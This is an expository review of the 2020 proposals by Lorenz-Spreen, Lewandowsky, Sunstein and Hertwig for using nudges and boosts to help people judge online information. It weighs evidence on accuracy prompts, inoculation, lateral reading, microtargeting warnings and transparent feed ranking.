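# Behavioural science for truth and autonomy online: the 2020 proposals of Lorenz-Spreen, Lewandowsky, Sunstein and Hertwig

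## The 2020 paper and its argument

*How behavioural sciences can promote truth, autonomy and democratic discourse online* (2020) is an eight-page article by Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, Stephan Lewandowsky, Cass Sunstein and Ralph Hertwig in the journal *Nature Human Behaviour*. The four authors think the design of search engines, news feeds and social media makes it needlessly hard to tell good information from bad. They want platforms to show people more about where content comes from and how it has spread, and people to get better at using such signals. They turn to behavioural science, the study of how people actually judge and choose, for help with both aims.

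The journal received the manuscript in July 2019, accepted it in April 2020 and published it online on 15 June 2020, a few months into the COVID-19 pandemic. The print version followed in November.

Lorenz-Spreen, the first author, is a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin and had earlier measured how quickly topics rise and fall in public attention. Lewandowsky, a cognitive psychologist at the University of Bristol, had worked for years on misinformation and why corrections often fail. Sunstein, of Harvard Law School, wrote *Nudge* (2008), a book about the best-known idea in behavioural policy, with the economist Richard Thaler. Hertwig, who directs the Center for Adaptive Rationality at the Berlin institute, had developed a rival idea, boosting, with the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff. Lorenz-Spreen, Lewandowsky and Hertwig conceived the project, and all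 four wrote the text. Sunstein disclosed occasional paid consulting for Facebook, one of the companies the paper criticises.

In *From clickbait to transparency*, the University of Bristol's press statement accompanying the paper, Lorenz-Spreen said the goal was to let users decide for themselves, "ideally, without having to rely on independent fact checkers".

### From attention to private regulation

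The argument starts with how platform companies make money. They sell advertisers access to people's attention, so they tune their algorithms to keep people on the screen. Meanwhile, the supply of content keeps growing and each topic gets less time. A hashtag stayed among Twitter's fifty most popular for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. Readers who once subscribed to a newspaper and let its editors do most of the selecting now make many small decisions about single articles from scattered sources. The old signs of quality, such as print, price and a familiar name, help them much less than before.

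The companies also know far more about their users than the users know about them. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues describe three dimensions of this advantage. A company's data go back further than a person's memory, as with the years of locations stored in Google Maps. The data also cover millions of people, so Amazon can predict what one customer wants from the purchases of similar customers. Finally, software can infer information that nobody provided, such as a person's taste in food from their movements between restaurants. From 300 Facebook likes, a statistical model can predict someone's personality traits better than their friends and family can. Users have little idea what data a company holds or why they were shown a particular post.

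The authors then claim that online communication is already regulated, and the rest of their argument depends on this. Laws do a little of the regulating, but search engines and recommender systems (software that picks items for each user) do most of it, and the public often cannot find out what goals their owners have set for them. In 2019, 55% of the world's internet users reached news articles through search or social media. When Facebook exempted politicians' advertisements from outside fact-checking, a private company settled a question about political speech for a very large audience. *Citizens Versus the Internet*, a longer companion review by Kozyreva, Lewandowsky and Hertwig (2020), likewise describes the internet as "a highly controlled environment" despite appearances.

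If that is right, a government that stays out leaves the regulating to the companies. This is a strong step in the argument, but it shows only that someone must arrange what people see, not that a public authority would arrange it better. The authors treat the reach of false information, and whether the public is becoming more polarised, as open scientific debates. Their case does not depend on false news being widespread, and their complaint about opaque private control would hold even if false news turned out to have a small audience.

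The authors argue that regulators who want to change the arrangement need behavioural research for three reasons. The first is that companies can weaken a rule through the way they design their interfaces. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's data protection law, companies were supposed to obtain informed consent, but many used dialogue boxes that treated a pre-ticked box or inactivity as consent. The second is that technology and its users adapt faster than rules about content, so a rule that treats only the symptoms soon fails. The third is the risk of censorship, since an official who orders platforms to delete or flag posts has to judge what the posts say.

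The authors would rather change what surrounds posts than remove them. They suggest that even a small change, WhatsApp's limit on how many times a user could forward a message, may have slowed the spread of misinformation in Brazil and India. The consent example also shows a weakness in their own proposals, because a company that can make a consent form ineffective can do the same to a requirement to display signals of quality. This is partly why they insist on research that is independent of the industry.

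### Cues from the content and cues from its context

The paper's proposals rely on cues, which are signs people can use to estimate an item's epistemic quality. Epistemic quality is how far the item can contribute to true beliefs, knowledge and understanding. Endogenous cues come from the content itself, such as its wording or claims. Exogenous cues come from the context, such as the references an article gives, its source, and the route by which it reached the reader.

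The authors concentrate on exogenous cues, such as the number of references or the publication date, which anyone can check. Software that analysed text in 2020 could not reliably separate fact from opinion or detect irony, and it confused extremist messages with messages against extremism because both used the same keywords. This objection to analysing content is weaker now that language models have become much better at interpreting text. The authors' other objection, which holds up better, is that judging content requires background knowledge of the issue, so an outsider can seldom check the judgment, and a censor can use it to disguise censorship.

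Their model is PageRank, the algorithm on which Google built its search engine. PageRank scores a web page by its place in the network of links, without having to interpret the text. A link from another page raises the score, and raises it more if many pages link to that other page.

PageRank also shows the limits of such cues, since a well-connected page can be wrong and a site owner who knows the rule has a motive to manufacture links. The boundary between the two types of cue is also less clear than the definitions suggest. The authors list "the objectivity of the language" among the exogenous cues for articles, although by their definition it belongs to the content.

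### Nudges and boosts

A cue works only if people notice it and know how to interpret it. The paper proposes two ways to achieve this, drawn from traditions with conflicting views of human reasoning.

Choice architecture is the way options are laid out, including their order, the defaults and what is visible. Thaler and Sunstein defined a nudge as a feature of that layout that predictably shifts behaviour while leaving every option open and financial incentives largely unchanged. It must also be easy and cheap to avoid. A cafeteria can nudge people towards fruit by placing it at eye level, but banning junk food would not be a nudge because it removes an option. In *Boosting*, the fullest current account of boosts, Herzog and Hertwig (2024) define them as interventions that improve people's competences to make informed choices in line with their own goals and preferences. They stress know-how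 over bare facts. For example, showing readers how to find out who runs a website gives them more to act on than warning them to distrust things online.

Nudges and boosts differ first in how much effort they require from the user. A default setting works even if the user gives it no attention, while a boost takes some effort and willingness to learn. Hertwig (2017), in *When to consider boosting*, concedes that nudging is likely to be more efficient where people lack the ability or motivation. The effort need not be large. In an experiment by Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer, people took less than two hours to learn to turn probabilities about medical tests into counts of patients, which makes the arithmetic far easier.

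That need for effort makes a boost visible, because nobody can acquire a skill without taking part. Nudges vary in how visible they are. Everyone can see a graphic health warning, but few diners notice that the order of a menu influences their choice. Hertwig regards a nudge as paternalistic if it would stop working once people knew about it, since people cannot easily reverse a choice when they do not know what shaped it.

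Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) propose a practical test for telling nudges from boosts. If behaviour returns to what it was once the intervention is removed, the intervention was probably a nudge. If the change persists, it was more likely a boost. The people who learned to convert probabilities could still do it fifteen weeks later, with no drop in performance. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff allow that a nudge people meet every day may also leave a habit behind. But lasting effects are more an aim of boosting than an established property of it, because very few studies, as Herzog and Hertwig acknowledge, have followed people for long enough to find out.

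The most important difference between nudges and boosts online is how much they depend on the designer's motives. A nudge reflects the intentions of whoever designs it, and on a commercial platform that person works for a company that benefits when users watch for longer. Herzog and Hertwig call nudging questionable wherever the designers may not be benevolent or private firms can create "toxic" choice architectures. A boost teaches a skill that people can use in any environment, including a hostile one. Kozyreva and colleagues prefer boosts largely for this reason, and add that well-meaning public designers have far fewer resources than commercial ones.

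Users can also apply nudges to themselves by arranging their own choice architecture, which Hertwig calls self-nudging. Herzog and Hertwig give the example of one sec, an app that makes users wait a few seconds before opening a site they have chosen to use less. After six weeks, users opened the targeted apps 57% less often.

Sunstein maintains that nudges preserve freedom of choice, but Hertwig told the Association for Psychological Science's interview column, *Back Page*, that a nudge "takes away some autonomy from the decision-maker". Nudging grew out of research on systematic errors in human judgement. Hertwig's school replies that simple rules of thumb often serve people well and that people can learn better ones. Herzog and Hertwig also cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Maier and colleagues that found no evidence for nudging after correcting for publication bias, the tendency for positive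 results to be published more often. They accept, however, that the evidence for default settings is robust. In *Moving from nudging to boosting* (2025), Hertwig, Michie and colleagues argue for empowering people to change their own behaviour.

The dispute over nudges and boosts hardly shows in the 2020 paper because most of its nudges are what Sunstein calls educative nudges, such as labels, reminders and disclosures, which inform people more than they steer them. Sunstein has written that "some of the best nudges are boosts", and Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff agree that educative nudges largely overlap with boosts meant for a single occasion. The contrast is sharp between a silent default and a lasting skill, but a line under a post that gives its number of references falls somewhere between the two.

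### Three settings, and what would count as a good intervention

The paper groups its proposals by the setting in which people encounter information. For each setting, it lists a problem, a type of cue, a nudge and a boost.

Online articles present readers with too much information from scattered sources. Cues such as cited references can help readers judge an article's epistemic quality. A nudge would draw their attention to these cues and to outside evidence. A boost would teach them to check the cues, for example by using a short decision tree or by looking a source up elsewhere, as fact-checkers do.

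Algorithmic curation is the automatic selection and ordering of search results, recommendations and news feeds. The problem is that the company knows more than its users and can use that knowledge to manipulate them without their noticing. The missing cue is a plain statement of the system's sorting criteria. A nudge would make people aware of what shapes their feed. A boost would help them nudge themselves towards better information, which requires a feed they can adjust.

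On social media, people see the reactions of their own contacts but little of the wider network. This encourages the false-consensus effect, in which people mistake the majority view among their contacts for the majority view in society. If one Facebook user in a million believed that the Earth is flat, the believers could still form a community of thousands and feel well supported. The authors want users to see cues about the whole network, including how many people saw a post and did nothing. A nudge would prompt users to consider these cues and the post's accuracy before sharing it. A boost would teach them to infer credibility from a post's social context and history.

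The settings overlap, since a single news story in a Facebook feed belongs to all three. Both types of remedy also depend partly on platforms. A school can teach a checking routine without Facebook's help, but people can read a sharing history only if the company discloses it.

The paper sets at least three criteria for future designs. An intervention must be transparent and trustworthy to the public. Designers must be able to standardise it within a category of content, so that all news articles, for example, carry comparable signals. It must also be hard to game for people who act in bad faith or whose interests conflict with those of users. The first and third criteria are in tension, because once a platform announces that references count in an article's favour, a propagandist can add references. The paper does not resolve this tension or score its own proposals against the criteria.

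They address the worry that such tools would mainly help people who are already well informed. They answer that a critical mass of users may be enough, as it was with the first contributors to Wikipedia. They reason that if enough readers reward well-sourced content, producers have a reason to supply it and everyone benefits. The paper supports this hope about how markets and crowds behave only with the Wikipedia analogy. Herzog and Hertwig are more guarded about boosting in general. They warn that it can widen inequality, because less educated people may find it harder to take up, and that an industry can use talk of personal competence to shift blame from itself onto individuals. They call boosts a first line of response, alongside slower measures such as regulation.

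The paper is a conceptual proposal and reports no new experiment. Its authors state that some of their recommendations still need testing in the places where people would use them. The earlier results they could cite were mixed. Reminders to think about accuracy before sharing had shown promise, as had a game in which players play a manipulator. Displaying a story's publisher more prominently, which seems to be a clear example of an exogenous cue, had done little to make people less susceptible to misinformation.

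## Helping readers check an article before believing or sharing it

Suppose a reader sees a friend's link to an article claiming that a common sweetener damages the liver. The reader has never heard of the website, knows little about the liver and could share the article with one tap. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues propose that the platform show facts about the article's context beside it (a nudge) and that the reader learn a routine for checking it (a boost).

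### Labels and a second click

Platforms could flag articles that rest on few or anonymous sources, as Wikipedia does. The flag reminds readers to check the article more carefully, and publishers can have it removed by naming their sources. Platforms could also disclose a site's confirmed owner and label pages run by state-controlled media. If a site about sweeteners belonged to a sugar company, for example, most readers would want to know. Another proposal is to link important concepts in the text prominently to vetted reference sources, so that readers can easily consult more than one source.

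None of these labels states whether the article is true. In *The Landscape of User-Centered Misinformation Interventions*, a review of 163 studies, Hartwig, Doell and Reuter (2024) regard this kind of approach as promising. They cite evidence that cues work better when they help people understand why a post may mislead them than when they only give a verdict.

Grüning and Kamin (2025), in *Prosocial Design in Trust and Safety*, call the direct evidence on source labels "promising but limited". They cite two online experiments in which credibility labels made participants less inclined to share misinformation. They also describe the implied truth effect, a side effect of fact-checking labels in which readers assume that unlabelled items are true. A flag for poor sourcing could mislead people in the same way, because a fabricated article with six references would not be flagged.

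The paper also suggests friction, which means making an action slightly harder. A reader who tries to share a poorly sourced article would see a pop-up listing the missing cues and have to click again to share it. The article stays online and anyone can still share it. Grüning and Kamin report that offensive tweets fell by 6% when Twitter used a similar pop-up to invite users to rewrite posts containing harmful language.

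*Self-certification*, an experimental paper, tested a step similar to the extra click, in which users vouch for a news post before sharing it. In an experiment with 434 participants, this step raised sharing discernment, the difference between people's willingness to share true and false content, by 0.23 on the researchers' measure. Media literacy advice raised it by 0.22, while a reminder to think about accuracy made no detectable difference.

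### Reminders to think about accuracy

That last result is awkward, because accuracy reminders were among the few interventions that the 2020 paper could cite as promising. An accuracy prompt can be as simple as asking someone to rate a single unrelated headline before they carry on scrolling. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, explain why this might work with a model of the value that a person expects from sharing an item *x*:

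U(x) = −a₁β_F F(x) + a₂β₂C₂(x) + … + a_kβ_kC_k(x)

F(x) stands for how false or misleading the item is, and each C(x) for some other feature, such as how funny it is or how well it fits the person's politics. The β terms measure how much the person cares about each feature. Each *a* is 1 if the person is attending to that feature and 0 if not, and nobody can attend to all of them at once. When a₁ is 0, falsehood drops out of the sum, however much the person dislikes spreading it. A prompt makes it more likely that a₁ is 1 without changing the person's preferences.

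In *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach* (2022), Pennycook and Rand pooled all 20 relevant experiments that their group had run in the United States between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. Prompts raised sharing discernment, the gap between people's willingness to share true and false headlines, by 72%, but cut their intentions to share false headlines by only 10%. A small cut can produce such a large percentage rise because discernment starts so low. In an invented example, people would share 40% of true headlines and 35% of false ones, a gap of 5 points. Cutting the second figure by a tenth, to 31.5%, widens the gap by 70%, to 8.5 points, but people would still share almost a third of the false headlines.

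Effects on live platforms are smaller still. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (2024) describes randomised trials with 33 million Facebook users and about 76,000 Twitter users. On Twitter, the advertisements reduced the sharing of low-quality content by 3.7% to 6.3% among people who had shared misinformation before. This reduction may be worthwhile because the advertisements don't require fact-checkers.

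Replications have been mixed. One team at first failed to reproduce an influential result on COVID-19 headlines and found a small effect only after collecting more data, according to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association by van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025). In another study, prompts had no effect on American conservatives or Spanish far-right voters. Pennycook and Rand saw no significant decay in the effect within their sessions, but they doubt that the effect of a single prompt lasts long, since attention shifts easily. Platforms would therefore have to repeat the prompts, but van der Linden and colleagues note that nudges seem to weaken as people see more of them.

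### Four questions

The paper's main boost for articles is a fast-and-frugal tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, each of which can end the decision. It could appear in a pop-up or a browser add-on. The authors adapted its criteria from the habits of professional fact-checkers:

1. Does the article provide hyperlinks to external references?
2. Do those links lead to relevant articles from reputable sources?
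3. Can the reader identify the source, for example from a clear web address or an "about" page?
4. Does an independent internet search turn up other reports of the story?

The reader rates an article "reliable" only if the answer to all four questions is "yes", and can stop at the first "no" and rate it "unreliable". The sweetener article might link to two medical journals and pass the first two questions, then fail the third because nobody can tell who runs the site. The order of the questions affects only how soon the reader can stop.

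To illustrate how strict the tree is, suppose a good article passes each of the four questions with probability 0.9, a bad one passes each with probability 0.5, and the answers are independent. The good article then passes all four about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), and the bad one about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). Readers would ask fewer than two questions on average about a bad article.

The tree rejects a third of the good articles, and how much this matters depends on how common bad ones are. Scharfbillig, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2026), in *Fractured Reality*, a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, put misinformation at roughly 1% to 10% of the news and civic content that people consume online. If 50 of 1,000 articles are bad, then with the same invented probabilities the tree approves 623 good articles and 3 bad ones, so nearly all the articles it approves are good.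 But it also rejects 327 good articles and 47 bad ones, so seven in eight of the articles it labels unreliable are good. "Not yet shown to be reliable" would be a more accurate label. A smaller share of the rejected articles would be good if people used the tree only for sites they do not know, where bad articles are presumably more common.

In practice, the answers to the decision tree's questions are not independent, because a careful fabricator can pass several at once. An honest local paper with an old-fashioned website fails the first question because it has no hyperlinks, and a genuine scoop fails the fourth because nobody else has the story yet. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues hope that people who use the tree often enough will start checking without it.

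### Leaving the page

Lateral reading means judging a source by leaving its page and looking up what others say about it. Answering the fourth question takes a little lateral reading, and fact-checkers do it from the start. A reader of the sweetener article would open a new tab, search for the name of the website and then search for the claim. The method makes sense because whoever runs a website controls everything on it, including the "about" page, but has much less control over what other people write about it.

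Van der Linden and colleagues say there is much less research on this kind of digital training than on general media literacy, but the early results they cite are encouraging. Training has improved lateral reading on social media, and other digital literacy courses have helped older adults tell false news from true. In two trials, the gains lasted at least three weeks but faded later.

Trials in India give the main reason for caution. One digital literacy intervention helped people in the United States and highly educated people in India to distinguish mainstream from false news, but it had little effect on rural Indians. In another Indian trial, an hour of media literacy teaching did not help people to spot health misinformation. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that such courses may have been too short, and cite a meta-analysis of 28 health-related programmes in which those lasting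 five hours or more worked better than those lasting less than one. That is plausible, but an eight-week online course in health literacy also produced no improvement. If the training works best for people with the most schooling, the critical mass of skilled users that Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues hoped for may not form where people need it most.

Many people may also not bother to check an article. Scharfbillig and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 97,000 internet users in which 25% said they would use a fact-checking website to verify something they suspected was false, and 35% said they would prefer an official source. They add that lateral reading is useful only if the search engine returns reliable information.

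### Learning the tricks in advance

Lateral reading takes time for every article. With inoculation, people make the effort beforehand, by learning common manipulation tactics so that they recognise them later. They receive a warning that someone may try to mislead them and see a weak version of the trick refuted. The training can cover a single false claim or a technique, such as emotional language or a false choice between two options. People can watch a short video or play a game such as *Bad News*, in which they act as a producer of misinformation. A trained reader might notice that the sweetener article opens with a frightening anecdote and offers no comparison group. These signs are in the content, so inoculation complements the paper's other proposals, which rely on context.

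Van der Linden and colleagues report that the effects last for at least a week, and for three months or more with short reminders. In a field study on YouTube, videos made people better at recognising manipulation techniques. Researchers dispute whether people become better at judging news or just more suspicious of it.

Researchers usually use signal detection theory to separate discrimination, the ability to tell true headlines from false ones, from response bias, here the readiness to say "false". A reader might see 100 false and 100 true headlines and reject 60 of the false ones and 20 of the true ones. After training, they reject 75 of the false ones and 35 of the true ones. They now catch more falsehoods because they have become readier to call any headline false, while their discrimination has barely changed.

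Stafford reports in *Helping people spot misinformation* that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham applied this analysis to existing inoculation experiments in 2023 and found that the training made people more suspicious but no better at discriminating between true and false news. *Re-examining the bad news game* gives the effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 conventionally counts as small. Among some 14,000 people who played *Bad News* online, discrimination improved by 0.17 while response bias shifted by 0.40. In a smaller study with a control group, trained players' discrimination improved by 0.09, which chance could explain, and their response bias shifted by 0.47. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* reports much the same from its own data.

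Supporters of inoculation answered with a larger analysis. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, including Lewandowsky (2025), reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that games and videos both improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall. But *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, which pools individual data from 30 experiments with 30,530 participants, reports that inoculation and media literacy training made people more suspicious overall without improving their discrimination, while paying people for correct answers did improve it.

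Stafford finds the larger analysis persuasive but worries that all 33 experiments come from one extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as false headlines that are unrealistically easy to spot, adding more of them does not remove it. Results from outside the usual settings are also reason for caution. *Bad News* did not improve people's discrimination of Indian headlines, and in *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, the accuracy version of the treatment helped with one of four types of statement, by 0.11 standard deviations. Inoculation probably improves some people's judgement of some material, but by less than its early results suggested.

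### Comparing the methods, and the cost to true news

Two larger projects examine these methods together. *Toolbox of individual-level interventions against online misinformation* sorts the interventions in 81 papers into nine types, including accuracy prompts, friction, inoculation and lateral reading. It catalogues the evidence and the methods behind it but does not test the interventions against each other. The mega-study *Combating misinformation* compared nine interventions by giving 33,233 participants in the United States the same true, false and misleading headlines on health and politics. According to Scharfbillig and colleagues, almost all of the interventions improved both people's judgements of accuracy and their sharing discernment, and media literacy tips did particularly well. This result is encouraging for the 2020 paper's approach, because the tips are among the easiest boosts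 to provide. But rating a headline is quite different from encountering the sweetener article, which the reader could open, check and discuss with the friend who posted it.

Scharfbillig and colleagues, who include Lorenz-Spreen, Lewandowsky and Hertwig, call the effects of such measures modest. Kozyreva and colleagues had acknowledged in 2020 that any behavioural intervention might have small effects, but still considered skills more dependable than a choice architecture that someone can override. That advantage depends on the skills lasting, and most of the gains that researchers have tracked over time have faded without reminders.

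A more serious objection is that these interventions may do harm. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports three survey experiments that tested fact-checking, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. People held fewer false beliefs afterwards but also became more sceptical, including of accurate information. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* describes the same pattern for cancer news.

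Van der Linden and colleagues reply that experiments may create the suspicion themselves by showing people more false items than true ones. They add that reputable outlets also publish sensational headlines, and a little more doubt about those may be healthy. They also note that giving people feedback on their answers can reduce the unwanted scepticism.

Discernment can improve even while trust in true news falls, so the mega-study does not settle the matter. It is evidence only against a uniform rise in suspicion, which would leave discernment unchanged. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an intervention lowers belief in false articles by 10 percentage points and in true ones by 4. Discernment rises by 6 points. But if 5 of every 100 articles are false, a reader would wrongly reject about eight more true articles for each additional false one they rejected. Whether that is worthwhile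 depends on the stakes, since believing one false story about a vaccine could do more harm than doubting several true ones about politics. Trials should at least report the change for true and false items separately.

### When references and websites cost almost nothing

Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues required the cues in their 2020 paper to be hard to game. Generative AI makes this requirement harder to meet, since anyone can now produce a reference list, an "about" page or an entire news site in minutes. Scharfbillig and colleagues warn that such tools allow large-scale manipulation through persuasive text, video and voice, though they see only limited evidence so far that AI has substantially changed recent elections.

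References can also mislead unintentionally. Stafford quotes a 2025 study, coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union and led by the BBC, in which 31% of AI assistants' answers about the news had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attributions. Newer models may do better, but an article drafted with such a tool can cite many sources that do not support its claims and still score highly on a cue that counts references.

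AI weakens some of the four questions more than others. It makes the first trivial to pass and the third easy. The second still helps if the reader opens the links, but a fabricator can cite real articles in respectable journals and misdescribe them, and few readers will check closely. Suppose a bad article now passes each of these three questions with probability 0.95 and still passes the last with probability 0.5. It gets through the whole tree 43% of the time, compared with 6% in the earlier example. If its makers also set up sister sites that repeat the story, and the last probability rises to 0.9, it gets through 77% of the time. These numbers are also invented, but they show how much then depends on the final question and on the word "independent" in it.

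The cues most likely to remain useful are those that a publisher cannot supply alone. Someone else has to confirm who owns a site, and years of coverage by separately owned outlets are difficult to fake. Lateral reading, which means checking what other sources say about a site, therefore seems more useful than counting references or judging how professional the site looks. But people can also manipulate the sources readers check. Scharfbillig and colleagues, who generally praise Wikipedia's resilience, cite reporting from January 2026 that a London public relations firm had rewritten entries for governments and billionaires.

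## Changing what the platform shows: feed ranking, targeting and social signals

A ranking algorithm had placed the friend's link to the sweetener article near the top of the reader's feed. A feed is harder to check than an article, because the user cannot see which posts the algorithm left out or why the rest appear in that order. The 2020 paper proposes that platforms show users the criteria behind the ranking and let users change them.

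### What the company knows about the person scrolling

The company's knowledge advantage over users grows as it keeps data for longer, covers more people and draws more inferences. Users can easily understand personalisation when it uses only recent information that they provided themselves. For example, a user who has just joined a running club's page knows why she sees its post about Sunday's race.

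Suppose instead that she lingered over posts about liver disease last winter. Many people who did the same later clicked on health scares, and a model now classifies her as anxious about her health. The sweetener article appears in her feed. She has forgotten the posts, cannot see what the others did and never told the company she was anxious. The authors call this kind of personalisation opaque and potentially manipulative.

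In surveys from the United States and Germany that the paper cites, 61% of respondents found personalisation unacceptable for political content, 57% for social media feeds and 51% for news. They were much more accepting of personalised commercial content.

### Recognising a targeted advertisement, and resisting it

Some posts in the feed are advertisements, and an advertiser can use inferred traits to show different people different messages about the same product or candidate. Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, tested a short exercise meant to help people notice such targeting. They showed British women aged 18 to 40 ten beauty advertisements, five written for extraverts ("Love the spotlight") and five for introverts. Each woman judged whether each advertisement targeted her personality.

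In the first experiment, half of the 284 participants first answered eight questions about how extraverted they were and saw how they compared with other people. The control group did the same for an unrelated trait, their affinity for technology. The control group judged 64% of the advertisements correctly, and the extraversion group judged 90% correctly. A second experiment, with 544 participants, tested parts of the exercise separately. Women who answered the extraversion questions but got no feedback scored 83%. Those who only read a description of extraversion scored 72%, about the same as those who read about the unrelated trait (70%).

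The description's failure matters for transparency in general. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues distinguish "nominal transparency", where a company discloses something, from "effective transparency", where users understand what it means for them. A notice that an advertisement targets extraverts may not help someone who has not thought about whether she is one. The test was also easier than recognising targeting in real life, since the researchers told participants that the advertisements targeted personality types and asked about only one trait. It measured whether the women recognised targeting, not whether they resisted it.

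In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) describe the effects they found as rather small. They simulated these effects at scale and estimated that matching a political message to people's personalities would persuade about an additional 2,490 of every 100,000 people who saw it. They counted people as persuaded if their rating of the message crossed the midpoint of a five-point scale, which does not mean they would change their vote.

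Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, then tested a warning. Each participant rated 15 real political advertisements from Facebook. Ten matched the participant's openness to experience, a personality trait, and five did not. Five of the matching advertisements came with a pop-up saying that the style seemed tailored to appeal to the participant. The table gives the results in points on a five-point scale of persuasiveness.

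| Study | Participants | Advantage of targeted over non-targeted advertisements | Reduction when a warning appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 0.215 | 0.026 |
| 2a | 432 | 0.149 | 0.033 |
| 2b | 669 | 0.171 | 0.063 |

Only the reduction in Study 2b was statistically distinguishable from zero. Carrella and colleagues regard all three reductions as practically nil because they fell within 0.126 points of zero. But that range is wide compared with the advantage itself, and the warning in Study 2b removed over a third of the advantage. The studies are good evidence that a warning leaves most of the advantage in place, but weaker evidence that it has no effect.

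The warning may have failed because participants knew that the researchers had taken their personality scores from earlier questionnaires, which is less objectionable than inferring them covertly. Some may even have taken the warning as confirmation that the advertisement suited them. Carrella and colleagues suggest combining warnings with the 2021 training, but it still seems unknown whether the training makes targeted messages less persuasive.

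### Likes, readers and sharing histories

The user can also misjudge how many people share her view. The 2020 paper illustrates this false-consensus effect with a small network in which people mostly connect with others who agree with them. One user sees four people on her side of a question and two on the other, and concludes that she is in the majority, although the whole network has five people on her side and eight on the other.

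A count of likes makes this worse, because it leaves out everyone who scrolled past. The authors suggest adding the number of readers, as in "4,287 of 1.5 million readers liked this article". That is about 0.3%, which looks much less like general agreement than the count alone. They also suggest showing the average reading time, since an article that most people abandon after a few seconds may be clickbait.

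The percentage can mislead, however. Most users react to only a few of the posts they see, so even a view that nearly everyone shares might earn likes from only 0.3% of readers. Someone who treated the percentage as a vote would go from overestimating support for a view to underestimating it. Platforms could reduce this problem by showing the usual rate for similar posts. Bias in the sample would be harder to correct, because the algorithm selected the 1.5 million people who saw the article.

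The paper's mock-up of a post shows how several cues might work together. The post reads "Recent news, you need to read this!", but the details beside it give 2018 as the date of first posting, so a user could tell from the date alone that somebody is recycling an old story. The details also include how many times accounts have posted the article (874), how many accounts have promoted it elsewhere (14) and links to the two sources it cites. Of the 125,000 people who have seen it, 456 liked it and 125 shared it. It has 1,657 comments, more than three for every like, which may mean that people are arguing about it.

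As a boost, the authors propose a pop-up showing a post's sharing cascade, the tree of accounts through which it travelled from its source to the user. Depth is the length of the longest chain of shares, and breadth is the largest number of shares at any one step. If eleven people share a post one after another, the cascade has a depth of 11 and a breadth of 1, whereas if all eleven share it directly from the source, it has a depth of 1 and a breadth of 11. The authors suggest that deep, narrow cascades indicate extreme or niche topics and broad ones indicate widely discussed issues. They concede that people would need practice to read the cascades.

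How broadly a post spreads is a doubtful sign of its quality, since a celebrity's false rumour also spreads broadly, and anyone who controls enough accounts can fake a broad spread. The timing of the shares seems more useful because it can reveal a burst of reposts from the same few accounts.

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of showing like counts relative to readership, or of a cascade display for ordinary users. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) uses screenshots of Reddit's page of popular posts to study how a post's rank and engagement figures affect people's perceptions of it, but it covers only the figures Reddit already shows.

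### A feed that displays its scores

The paper includes a mock-up of a feed that shows each post's ranking score, which is the sum of points for recency, total likes, the number of references and friends' engagement. The feed also labels each item as news, a friend's post or an advertisement. The last column below shows what happens if the user sets friends' engagement to zero.

| Post | Recency | Likes | References | Friends | Score | Score without friends |
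|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News story A | 8 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 19 | 17 |
| Friend's post A | 6 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Friend's post B | 1 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| News story B | 7 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 11 | 11 |

News story B rises from last place to second, although nothing about it has changed. It ranked low before only because none of the user's friends had reacted to it. In general, each post's score is w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_kc_k, where the c terms are its points on each criterion and the w terms are the weights the user chooses. All the weights are 1 in the original feed.

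The visible scores and labels are a nudge, because they inform users without requiring anything of them. Setting the weights is self-nudging, which the authors class as a boost, though the skill is useful only while the company keeps offering the sliders.

A real feed would also be harder to explain than the mock-up. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, note that X, formerly Twitter, ranks posts partly by predicting what a user will do, and weights a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Displaying that weight would show a user what the company prioritises, but not why the model predicted that she would reply.

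### What engagement-based ranking promotes

Epstein and colleagues tested whether X promotes posts that fit its users' values. In autumn 2024 they recruited 715 American users and asked them about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring. A language model rated how strongly the posts in their feeds expressed the same values. The posts of the accounts people followed fitted their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. But when the researchers looked at which of these posts the algorithm was more likely to promote, the correlation was −0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a replication, it was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans.

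Replies may explain this. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but Democrats' replies leaned slightly towards things that did not. If someone replies to a post because it offends her and the algorithm counts the reply as strong interest, she will see more posts like it. *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a Stanford HAI news item about the study, goes too far in stating that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, since the paper found no such pattern for likes and reposts. The evidence on replies is thin, because they made up only 6.8% of engagements and the analysis covered 961 engagements by 149 people. Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs a causal test.

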